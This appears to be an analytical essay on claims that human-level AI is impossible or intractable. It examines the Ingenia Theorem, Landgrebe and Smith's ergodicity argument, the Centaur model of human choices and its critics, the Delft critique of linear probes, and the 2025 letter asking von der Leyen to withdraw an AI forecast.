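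Guerzhoy argues that this poses a dilemma for anyone who believes that minds are physical. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He mentions that a selection effect could explain the second possibility, because only a planet where it happened would have anyone to wonder about it. He finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP. But it is easier still to reject the intractability assumption, which his own critique says van Rooij and colleagues have not proved.

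Van Rooij and colleagues do not answer the objection directly in the main text of their article. The group's closest answer is a 2020 paper by Rich and colleagues on theories that rely on evolution to explain how people can think fast enough. One of these theories says that the mind has a toolbox of simple rules, assembled by evolution, that are quick to use and give good enough results in the situations a creature meets. Rich and colleagues prove that their formal version of assembling this toolbox is intractable, and they prove the same for the other two theories they examine.

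They also found the opposite problem in the classical theory, on which people choose the action with the highest expected utility. Creatures that choose this way could evolve tractably, but they would face intractable computations whenever they had to act. Appealing to evolution therefore does not give rival theories the advantage their supporters expect.

These results are a reason not to assume that evolution easily finds good designs. But evolution did produce minds, so if a formal version of its task is intractable, either the real task was easier in some way that the formal version leaves out, or evolution was extraordinarily lucky. A defender of machine learning can make the same argument about AI-by-Learning.

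The group could give a stronger answer, that evolution never had to solve Dr. Ingenia's problem. She has to match the behaviour of a species that already exists, whereas evolution had no such target and kept whatever survived and reproduced. Producing some creature or other is much easier than reproducing a particular one, so the existence of people does not show that an engineer can feasibly copy them from samples of what they do. The drawback of this answer is that if engineers also give up the target and accept any system with the breadth of human cognition, however unlike a person it is, AI-by-Learning no longer describes what they are trying to do.

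Childhood is a closer match to AI-by-Learning. A child observes what people do in various situations and comes to behave like them. It does not need a method that works for every source, and a child who grew up among Hirahara's scrambled shares would not learn to predict the hidden bit. But evolution adapted its brain to learning from people, and it also has a body and other people who respond to what it does. Childhood shows that learning to behave like a human is feasible from the right starting point. Neither childhood nor the theorem settles whether engineers can find such a starting point.

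### From the theorem to the press release

The group has drawn claims of very different strength from this proof. The theorem is that, if the usual conjectures hold, no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning for every efficiently sampleable distribution. It does not give the number of bits at which learning becomes infeasible or the number of years learning would take.

The proof does not even show that the time required grows exponentially. A method that takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps is slower than any polynomial one for large enough $n$, so it counts as intractable. At $n = 100$ it needs about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in about five and a half hours. At $n = 1000$ the same machine would need about 25 trillion years. Finding out where human behaviour falls on this scale would require knowing the running time of the best method and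 the size of the situations that matter.

The most modest conclusion van Rooij and colleagues draw in the article is that AGI is not inevitable. Guerzhoy accepts this too, and it does not need the theorem, because nobody has shown that the search must succeed. Their stronger claim, that inevitability is a logical contradiction, would follow only if the theorem applied to human behaviour. Also, many people who expect AGI soon are forecasting from recent progress, and a forecast can be badly wrong without being self-contradictory.

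Guerzhoy mainly disputes the abstract's stronger claim that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". The group later writes that there is no way to turn the creation of minds into a procedure or to automate it. To support either claim, they would need to show that their result for arbitrary sources also holds for people.

In a September 2024 press release, Radboud University went even further, calling AGI "impossible" and saying that there would never be enough computing power to create it with machine learning. According to the article, human-like AI is possible in principle, which someone who read only the press release could easily miss. The claim about computing power also requires an estimate of how much would be needed, which does not follow from the theorem.

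### A different argument for impossibility

Since their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued that AGI is impossible. They restated the case in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they say that their argument does not depend on computing speed or hardware. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a person in a natural and social environment, and that nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system, so a computer would have no model to run.

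Much of their case depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one history for long enough gives the same averages as looking across all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, reaching about 130 times the original stake after 100 rounds. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 has only about 0.5% of the stake left.

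Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour and its surroundings are also non-ergodic, in a more complicated way. The standard guarantees for machine learning assume that the inputs a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith say this assumption never holds for human intelligence, because people and their environment keep changing in ways that past examples do not cover.

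For the sake of their proof, van Rooij and colleagues assume that Dr. Ingenia can draw perfect samples from a fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith deny that she could have such samples. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would therefore still hold if the Ingenia Theorem were refuted, and showing that they are wrong about ergodicity would not fix any flaw in the theorem.

The usual objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that a brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. They reply that this principle is only a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and initial state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. This is a good reason not to expect an exact copy of someone's brain, but a weaker argument against AGI, because engineers do not have to copy a brain particle by particle to build something with the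 same abilities.

When the distribution changes, a low error in training no longer guarantees a low error in use, but a system may still work if what it has learned also holds in the new conditions. Evolution and childhood shaped human brains entirely in past environments, yet people still manage in situations that nobody has been in before. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people can do this without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence, but they insist that no mathematical model can capture it. This amounts to rejecting computationalism, which van Rooij and colleagues grant at the start of their proof.

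## Whether existing AI systems are only decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues call current AI systems decoys: systems that look like minds but do not behave even approximately like people. Researchers can test this claim directly, and it could be true even if the Ingenia Theorem does not apply to human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that existing AI systems are only decoys because, in their view, systems built in a feasible time cannot have met even Dr. Ingenia's low standard. But a problem that is hard in general can still be solved in particular cases. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet software regularly finds the shortest trip through hundreds of them.

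The claim is also hard to believe for typed conversation. Even a program that always answers "I don't know" may do better than chance, and chatbots often reply with something a person might have written.

The group also predicts, more plausibly, that rigorous tests will show that AI systems behave qualitatively differently from people, and cites studies of speech recognition and language comprehension in which the apparent likeness disappeared. But they add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. If passing a test only ever shows that the test was too easy, no result can count against the thesis. A fairer trial would use tests designed for another purpose, such as the many experiments psychologists have developed to study how people learn and decide.

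### A model trained on ten million human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what participants in such experiments will do next. They transcribed 160 experiments into text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and every choice the participant made. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Many of the experiments study learning and decision-making. In a two-armed bandit task, for instance, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying both against sticking with the one that seems better.

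Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on ordinary text. They left its parameters unchanged, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original count, and adjusted only those. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

For the main test, they held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Before every choice, Centaur received a record of what the participant had seen and done so far and assigned a probability to each possible next choice. If it gave probability $p$ to the choice the person made, its score for that choice was $-\ln p$, so lower scores are better. A model that always assigns equal probabilities in a two-option experiment scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

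| Model | Average score | Equivalent probability for the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Psychologists had developed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment, and Centaur beat them in all but one case. The comparison is somewhat unfair because psychologists normally fit such a model to each individual, whereas here each model used one set of parameters for everyone.

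Centaur also did well in experiments it had not seen (lower scores are better). Its training data included a decision task about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. When the story was about magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51 at predicting people's choices and the specialised model 0.61. In a bandit task with three machines, which the training data did not include, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. In logical reasoning, a domain Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out, it scored 1.65 and plain Llama 1.92.

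These results bear on the claim that existing systems do not meet the theorem's standard. Dr. Ingenia's program has to produce one behaviour in response to a situation, which can include a participant's earlier choices. By that standard, Centaur easily beats chance in these experiments. Much cruder programs would too, because in many bandit tasks some people choose one machine and some choose the other, so either choice counts as human-like.

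The group has since narrowed its claim. In a footnote to the preprint of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", but say the theorem excludes doing so across all domains. In the preprint's main text, they still say that decoys cannot possibly approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. In the version published in June 2026, they say that decoys cannot realistically do so in any reliable domain-general way.

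Centaur does not refute this narrower claim. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset leaves out experiments that can't be described in words, and that its participants come mostly from rich Western countries. Even 160 laboratory tasks cover very little of what people do. But nobody has said how many tasks a model would have to cover before those tasks no longer count as well-circumscribed, so the group making the claim can always say that the latest success was on too small a domain.

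### Predicting people and acting like them

A model can predict people well without being able to act like them. Suppose a participant chooses one slot machine 55 times and then the other 45 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, missing only the switch. But a program that plays the game by this rule never switches machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur both ways on three tasks in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. The title refers to AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, because Binz and colleagues had suggested that scientists could use Centaur to try out experiments on simulated participants.

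In the first task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the two swapped. People notice the change and switch after several trials. Centaur predicted another player's choices better than plain Llama did, but it switched only weakly when it played by itself. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's behaviour looked more like a normal reversal, so the extra training on human choices had apparently made Centaur worse at switching. The choices both models had to predict came from a simulated learner instead of people, which is a weakness of the test.

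The second was the horizon task, in which participants make four instructed choices and then either one or six free ones. When people have six free choices, they explore more at first because they can use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect when Namazova and colleagues ran it alone, and its share of good choices did not rise as people's did.

Binz and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The results may conflict because the two teams measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared the distributions of rewards and of an exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how choices changed with the number of trials left. A model can match people's distributions without matching how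 their choices change over the trials.

The last was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not trained on. Participants have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by keeping to the old rule and by losing track of the current one. A specialised model also beat it at prediction.

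Three tasks are not many, but two of them were designed specifically to measure switching after a reversal and exploring more when there is time to benefit. The results support the group's prediction that stricter tests reveal differences, but they are weaker evidence for its explanation that the errors result from intractability and will remain large. Namazova and colleagues write that Centaur does not "yet" meet the standard for a simulated participant, and they suggest building known mechanisms into such models and agreeing on benchmarks for the behaviour the models generate.

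### Success at a task is not human-likeness

A program that worked out every new rule in the card test at the first opportunity and never slipped afterwards would do better than people but be less like them. Binz and colleagues even count one of Centaur's failures in its favour, because human participants showed the same weakness. In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%.

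The distinction affects how to read the 2024 article's claim that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up". If performance means likeness to people across all situations, better results in mathematics or programming do not settle whether the claim is true. Van Rooij and colleagues also expect scores to rise, and they quote Abeba Birhane and colleagues' reminder that models are only ever accurate by some metric on some dataset.

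However, many readers will take "cannot scale up" as a forecast that AI progress is about to stall, and the group's later statements encourage that reading. Van Rooij and Guest write in the 2026 article that engineers face diminishing returns as the domain becomes more complex. In Radboud University's press release for the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that companies using astronomical resources to reach human-level cognition "won't even be able to get close".

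The claim that existing AI systems are only decoys looks weak as a forecast of what they can do, because they have kept improving on difficult tests since 2024. The rate of improvement is harder to determine, because a score can depend on the software around a model as well as on the model itself, and a test can't measure further progress once systems can do its hardest tasks. But neither problem suggests that progress has stalled.

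Such progress does not refute the theorem, which concerns programs that act like people. A company that wants software to write proofs or repair code does not need it to match the distribution of human behaviour. It can also train the software on whether the proof is valid or the code runs, information that Dr. Ingenia's samples of human behaviour may not contain. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how capable AI systems will become, whether or not they are decoys.

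### Makeism

Suppose a future model did pass every test of human-likeness. The group would still deny that it explained the mind. They call the opposing view makeism, and Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy* (2025), describe it as taking computationalism to imply some or all of the following:

- people can remake cognition in a computer;
- remaking it would be enough to explain or understand it;
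- nobody can explain or understand it without remaking it.

Van Rooij and colleagues find this attitude throughout the history of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Twenty years later Wendy Lehnert recommended writing programs that answer questions, because a program's failures show what its author's theory has missed. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that failures are informative, but object to the further step of treating a working program as an explanation.

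They reject the first part of makeism because of the Ingenia Theorem, so that objection is only as strong as the case for applying the theorem to people. Their objection to the second part rests instead on multiple realisability, the principle that different algorithms can solve the same problem and different physical systems can run the same algorithm. A computer can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, or by inserting each item in its place among those already sorted. Brains and suitably arranged water pipes can sort too. If there were 100 possible algorithms and 100 ways to build each, someone who saw only the sorted list would have 10,000 candidate explanations.

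The group says that comparing a model with brain scans does not solve this. Parts of a digital clock correlate with parts of an analogue one because both keep time, although they work quite differently. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with participants' brain scans and found that its internal activity predicted them better than plain Llama's did, though when people were reading sentences the correlation improved by only about 0.007. On the group's argument, even a large improvement would not show that Centaur works like a brain.

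*Modern Alchemy* illustrates the temptation with porcelain. Europeans wanted to copy the porcelain they bought from China, and tried glass, soapstone and animal bones before the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. In 1794 Josiah Spode produced bone china, which is made with cattle bone ash and is whiter and more translucent than other porcelain. It worked well as fine white tableware, but a historian who assumed the Chinese had used Spode's recipe would be wrong. Guest and colleagues argue that scientists treat the mind as a substance like porcelain when they look for structural similarities between brains and neural networks. They think this is inconsistent with the belief that the mind is a computer, since two computers can do the same thing with different parts.

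### Three traps for psychologists

In a 2026 article, Van Rooij and Guest apply these arguments to psychology, which they think is vulnerable after the replication crisis, when many published findings failed to hold up in repeat experiments. They warn against believing that AI systems are minds, that AI systems are theories of the mind, or that researchers can automate cognitive science.

Van Rooij and Guest counter the second belief by pointing out that people could predict the tides long before they could explain them. A tide table lists the water level at each date and time but contains nothing about the moon. They think of a model fitted to human behaviour as a compressed table that also estimates the missing entries. They add that a task is not the same as a capacity, so a model of what people do in a bandit experiment is not yet a theory of decision-making, which also includes choosing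 a career or deciding whom to trust.

Psychologists can agree with most of this without accepting the Ingenia Theorem. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment on Centaur, argues that the model leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it. It also notes that Binz and colleagues claimed the first true unified model of human cognition in an early version of the Centaur paper, then toned this down for publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's match with human behaviour as a sign that it shares underlying mechanisms with humans. In *Nature*, Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning their model into a theory as the next step.

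They also show how a predictive model can help with that step. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of varying reliability had rated as good or bad. An AI model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and scored it with a standard measure of fit on which lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the formula was clearly missing something. In the choices that only Centaur had predicted correctly, they saw that people sometimes preferred the product with fewer good ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. A formula that blends the two rules scored 71.7. It is short enough for a person to read, and it is a claim about how people decide. A tide table can be useful in the same way, by showing what an explanation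 of the tides still gets wrong.

### Computation as a constraint on theories

The group instead proposes the tractability test that van Rooij had used since her dissertation, as an example of what AI should mean within psychology. A researcher states a capacity as a problem with a precise input and output, leaving open which algorithm solves it and how the brain runs that algorithm. If the problem proves intractable, the researcher looks for the smallest revision that keeps the theory's main idea, or starts again.

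Simulations can serve as thought experiments in this approach. For example, a researcher can damage an artificial network to see what a theory implies about brain injury, without claiming that the network is a small brain. Van Rooij and colleagues admit that the approach is slow, but they say cognitive science cannot go any faster.

Other researchers are trying to speed it up considerably. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes a cycle in which a model such as Centaur generates behaviour for a new experiment and a later step builds theories from it. The model could, for example, simulate a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task. The proposal requires continual checks against data from real people, which are clearly necessary given Namazova and colleagues' results.

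A first trial, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), followed in September. It used AI agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 25 simulated Centaur participants in each experiment. It then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with people that had not been used to develop them. According to its subtitle, such theories can generalise to humans. All the experiments involved choices between two options, so the trial did not produce a theory of decision-making in van Rooij and Guest's sense, but it suggests that at least some of the work can be automated.

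Van Rooij and Guest's main argument against automation is that finding theories of cognition is itself intractable. But they also say that cognitive science is a cognitive activity, so the same limits apply to scientists. Human researchers have no fast and reliable procedure for finding true theories either, yet they make some progress by proposing theories and discovering what is wrong with them. Intractability rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to work, but it does not show that a fallible machine must do worse than human researchers.

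Guest also raises two practical worries in the press release, that researchers who let AI take over may get stuck in existing theories and that future scientists may lose skills. Both could happen even if the machines' theories were fairly good.

### Models that can do what people do

The 2026 article appeared in a special issue whose *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human and Machine Intelligence* lists building computational models of mental processes among the uses of AI in psychology. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) makes a detailed case for this use. Carvalho, at Harvard, and Lampinen, at Google DeepMind, want models that can perform the same range of tasks as people, starting from realistic input such as photographs or speech. They also want a simpler account of how the models do it.

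They do not defend Centaur as such a model. Like the Radboud group, they want theory to guide the modelling, and they see black-box models trained to reproduce experimental data mainly as possible aids for designing experiments. They disagree with the group over whether a system that performs a task can be part of an explanation.

One of their examples concerns the medial temporal lobe, a brain region important for memory. Researchers had argued for years about whether people also need it to pick the odd one out from a set of pictures. Some found that patients with damage there had trouble with "complex" pictures, and others found no such effect. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through a neural network trained for vision. People could manage without the medial temporal lobe when the network's output was enough to identify the odd picture, but needed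 it when the output was not enough. Earlier researchers had called both kinds of picture complex. Bonnen and colleagues used the network as a measuring instrument and did not have to assume that it was a mind. The Radboud group could probably accept this use of a model as non-makeist.

Carvalho and Lampinen also offer an answer to the problem of too many candidate algorithms. In a small artificial world of about 13 locations, a person who plans a route on the spot looks the same as one who remembers a plan made earlier. In a larger world, planning takes noticeably longer, so reaction times can separate the two. Testing a wider range of tasks therefore eliminates candidates that a simple experiment cannot distinguish. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of observations, so this will never leave only one candidate, but the group's tractability test has the same limit.

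In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a shorter version of the argument, Lampinen warns against "setting your own homework". A researcher who believes that the mind works by logic will tend to invent a logic puzzle, build a system that solves it and conclude that people think in the same way. But such a system doesn't explain how people know when to use strict logic and when not to.

A vision researcher replied beneath the post that simple experiments do not have this drawback when the participants are people. Adults come to the laboratory with a lifetime of rich experience, and an artificial picture can reveal which solution their brains use. If a model responds differently from people when the experimenter alters the picture, it uses a different solution, however well it recognises ordinary photographs. The researcher also objected that many of these models learn from orders of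 magnitude more data than any person does, and took this as a sign that the models lack biases people are born with.

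## Dutch challenges to AGI claims by researchers, companies and officials

Critics elsewhere in the Netherlands have objected to claims about AGI without relying on the Ingenia Theorem. In 2024 researchers at Delft University of Technology argued that their colleagues were reading too much into patterns inside AI models. In late 2025 a professor in Groningen predicted that the generative AI bubble would burst, and Dutch academics joined an open letter asking the president of the European Commission to withdraw a forecast about AI. These critics dispute different things. Someone can think AGI is possible but distant, or have no view on whether it is possible or how soon it might arrive, and still think the evidence offered for it is bad.

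### A map of the world in an untrained network

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that Llama 2, a language model from Meta, had learned a map of the world. Their paper went viral on X, and some people took it to show that language models do more than repeat patterns from text. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) responded at the International Conference on Machine Learning with *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*. They argued that much simpler models, which nobody calls intelligent, contain similar patterns.

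Gurnee and Tegmark had found their map with a linear probe. When a language model processes a word such as "Paris", each of its layers produces a long list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_h$, called activations. A linear probe predicts some outside quantity $y$, such as latitude, by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_h z_h.$$

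The researcher chooses the weights that work best for one set of places, then tests them on other places. The language model itself does not change. If the predictions are good, the activations contain information about latitude in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The Delft group drew a similar map using an untrained neural network. They took 4,217 places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, all in countries near the top of the FIFA football ranking, and described each by ten features, including noisy versions of its longitude and latitude. They added 490 columns of random numbers and fed all 500 features into a layer of 400 neurons with random connections. After fitting a probe to 3,374 of the places, they used it to predict the coordinates of the other 843. The predictions were imperfect but clearly related to the true locations.

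This works because random connections mix the inputs without destroying their information. Each neuron receives a different mixture of the 500 features, and with 400 mixtures, the probe can find weights that largely undo the mixing.

However, the network had the coordinates from the start. Each noisy coordinate was half the true value plus half of a small random number, so doubling it typically gives the true value to within about five degrees. A language model, by contrast, can connect the word "Paris" with 49 degrees north only because of its training. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that Llama 2's training data very likely included coordinates, since it included Wikipedia. That would explain where the map came from, but the model would still have had to learn which coordinates belong to which name. An untrained language model that received only place names would have been a fairer comparison.

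Their next example uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, rather than a neural network. Economists often use it to compress the interest rates a government pays on debts of different lengths into a few numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the rates, chosen to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. For US government debt, the first number closely tracked the average interest rate, and the second tracked the gap between ten-year and three-month rates, which many investors use to predict recessions. The method finds these patterns by construction, and nobody thinks it understands recessions.

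The group also trained a small network to predict American economic growth from the same interest rates, forcing all the information through a layer of six neurons. A probe recovered both the level and the gap from those six activations reasonably well, though the group tested the probe on the same data they had used to fit it. Adding one of the activations to a simple statistical model of growth slightly improved the model. Patterns inside a network can therefore be useful to economists whether or not the network understands anything.

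### Hawks, doves and inflation

The experiment closest to Gurnee and Tegmark's used FOMC-RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained to classify sentences from the US Federal Reserve by whether they favour high interest rates ("hawkish") or low ones ("dovish"). Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes that predicted inflation and bond yields from the model's activations. As in earlier studies, predictions from later layers tended to be better. Overall, the probes' predictions did not differ significantly in quality from those of a simple model that used only past values of the same series.

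The group then tested whether the inflation probe had detected any understanding of prices. The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences like "Consumer prices are at all-time highs" than for sentences about falling prices. But it also predicted high inflation for sentences like "The number of hawks is at all-time highs" and low inflation for sentences about a shortage of doves. The effect was only somewhat weaker for birds than for prices. Altmeyer and colleagues concluded that these findings fit the description of language models as parrots.

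This test is weaker than it looks. It used only ten sentences of each kind. The group wrote five and picked the other five from ChatGPT's suggestions after sorting those by the probe's predictions. This may have favoured sentences that the probe misclassified. They also closely copied the wording of the price sentences and chose birds whose names are central bank jargon. Most importantly, they had fitted the probe only to Federal Reserve sentences, so it was never fitted to tell prices from birds. FOMC-RoBERTa's activations may distinguish the two well in a way that the probe was not fitted to detect.

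### Why such patterns are weak evidence

The group's general argument still holds despite these problems. A finding supports a hypothesis only if it is less likely when the hypothesis is false. Suppose probes find a map in 95% of models that understand geography and in 90% of models that don't. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a model understood geography should raise this to only about 10.5% after seeing the map. Altmeyer and colleagues want researchers to start by assuming that a model has merely combined features of its training data, and to claim progress towards AGI only after it passes a test that such a model would probably fail.

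The Delft experiments found a map in an untrained network, but by the same calculation, this does not show that Llama 2 lacks understanding if models with and without understanding both contain maps.

The group thinks AI researchers are especially likely to skip the harder tests. They face pressure to publish impressive results, and people readily see minds where there are none. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers saw stories in the movements of simple shapes. In a 2024 study, participants did better at a task when they wrongly believed an AI was helping them.

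Companies also have commercial reasons to overclaim. Google DeepMind called AlphaGeometry, its program for solving difficult geometry problems, a milestone towards AGI. Altmeyer and colleagues object that Euclidean geometry is a closed system of axioms and that researchers were already working in the 1950s on programs to prove its theorems. A faster geometry solver may be an achievement, but they do not think it shows that a program can handle other kinds of problem.

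Some later research uses stronger tests than probes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity in the model that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This showed that the model used the information about Texas to reach its answer, while a probe could have shown only that the information was present.

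Other results are closer to the Delft group's suspicions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, which it had not needed to predict the orbits. The two studies suggest that a model can work through intermediate steps on one task and rely on shortcuts on another, so a single experiment is unlikely to settle whether models "understand".

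*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025), which cites the Delft paper, makes the broader objection that AGI is the wrong goal.

### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 May 2025 that the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, according to the text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. When the EU negotiated its current budget in 2019 and 2020, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She used this example of how quickly circumstances change to argue for a more flexible budget, as the EU had committed 90% of the current one in advance.

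The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind this statement. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

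On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter with 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, as reported in MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Over 200 academics had signed by 14 November. They asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, check companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

Several of the signatories were Dutch or worked in the Netherlands. Lapra, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, posted some of the names, including Guest, van Rooij, Blokpoel and de Haan from the circle around the Ingenia Theorem. Lapra also listed Roel Dobbe, who works on public interest AI, and the language researcher Mark Dingemanse. Another commenter wondered why so many signatories were Dutch. The list is unofficial, but the names suggest that the Radboud group's network was part of the reason.

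The letter's opening, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), attributes von der Leyen's forecast to the three chief executives. It calls their claims marketing statements "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". It does not mention Bengio, a professor in Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He does not run an AI company, so "marketing" does not describe all of the Commission's sources. Still, the Commission should have been able to say what evidence those four people had, not just list their names. "Formal proof" is an odd thing to ask of a forecast, because nobody can prove in advance when a technology will arrive.

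According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's words, "we expect this to happen already next year", unless approaching human reasoning means something well short of reaching it. Her argument for a flexible budget did not depend on when this would happen.

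The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman because the Commission's answer contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT. The Commission responded to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* by saying that people always oversee its use of AI.

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak, who works at the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability in Dublin, point out that the Commission also expects, in its AI Continent plan, that the next generation of models will bring a leap towards AGI. They worry that such expectations, whether in a speech or a plan, are shaping expensive decisions, including a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

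Better advice would not necessarily have made the European Commission more sceptical. The Commission says that experts its AI Office convened in a forum on frontier AI expect one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history. Independent scientists disagree about AI too, so the Commission would still have had to compare their reasons.

### The forecast and what happened in 2026

Von der Leyen's forecast has held up well if "approach human reasoning" means solving some problems that had defeated human experts. In 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old proposal by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. AI results on other difficult tests have also kept improving.

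Mathematicians disagree about how much such results mean. According to Futurism, more than 150 mathematics experts signed a declaration warning governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's ability to solve complex mathematical problems. Leiden University (2026) reported in June that more than 2,300 people had endorsed a declaration on AI and mathematics. One supporter, the theoretical physicist and former Dutch education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf, said that automated proofs were fundamentally affecting mathematics and wanted common standards to protect human understanding.

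If "human reasoning" means everything people can reason about, success in mathematics is not enough, and the Commission's forecast remains unconfirmed. The letter's complaint that the Commission had not justified its forecast is stronger than any suggestion that AI was nowhere near human reasoning, because a badly supported forecast can still turn out to be largely right.

### A bubble, but not the end of AI

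In October 2025, Michael Biehl, a professor of machine learning at the University of Groningen, told Charlotte Vlek in *The GenAI-bubble will burst, but don't give up on AI altogether* that people would sooner or later recognise generative AI as an illusion promoted by large technology companies. He said that these systems inherently produce false statements and physically impossible videos, and that the next version will not fix this.

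He was also unimpressed by reports that chatbots had passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He said that ChatGPT passed only after receiving specific instructions on how to behave, and that there is no agreement on how long the test should last or how competent the judge must be.

Biehl fears that when the bubble bursts, the media and the public will turn against everything called AI. He wants to preserve the older, broader field, including programs that help doctors analyse medical data or discuss a diagnosis, and systems that give arguments for their conclusions. He urged colleagues not to exploit the hype and suggested avoiding the term "AI" as much as possible.

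This warning combines a prediction about investment with a judgement about technology, and one could be right without the other. Investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many did on railways and internet companies. Biehl gave no date for the crash, so a delay would not prove him wrong. His technical judgement is easier to question. He said that even the largest language models put sentences together and imitate or reproduce their training data. If OpenAI's mathematical result holds up, that is a poor description of a system that disproved a conjecture people had failed to settle for 80 years. Even if errors are intrinsic to these systems, they may become rare enough for many uses.

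### Impossible, distant or unproven

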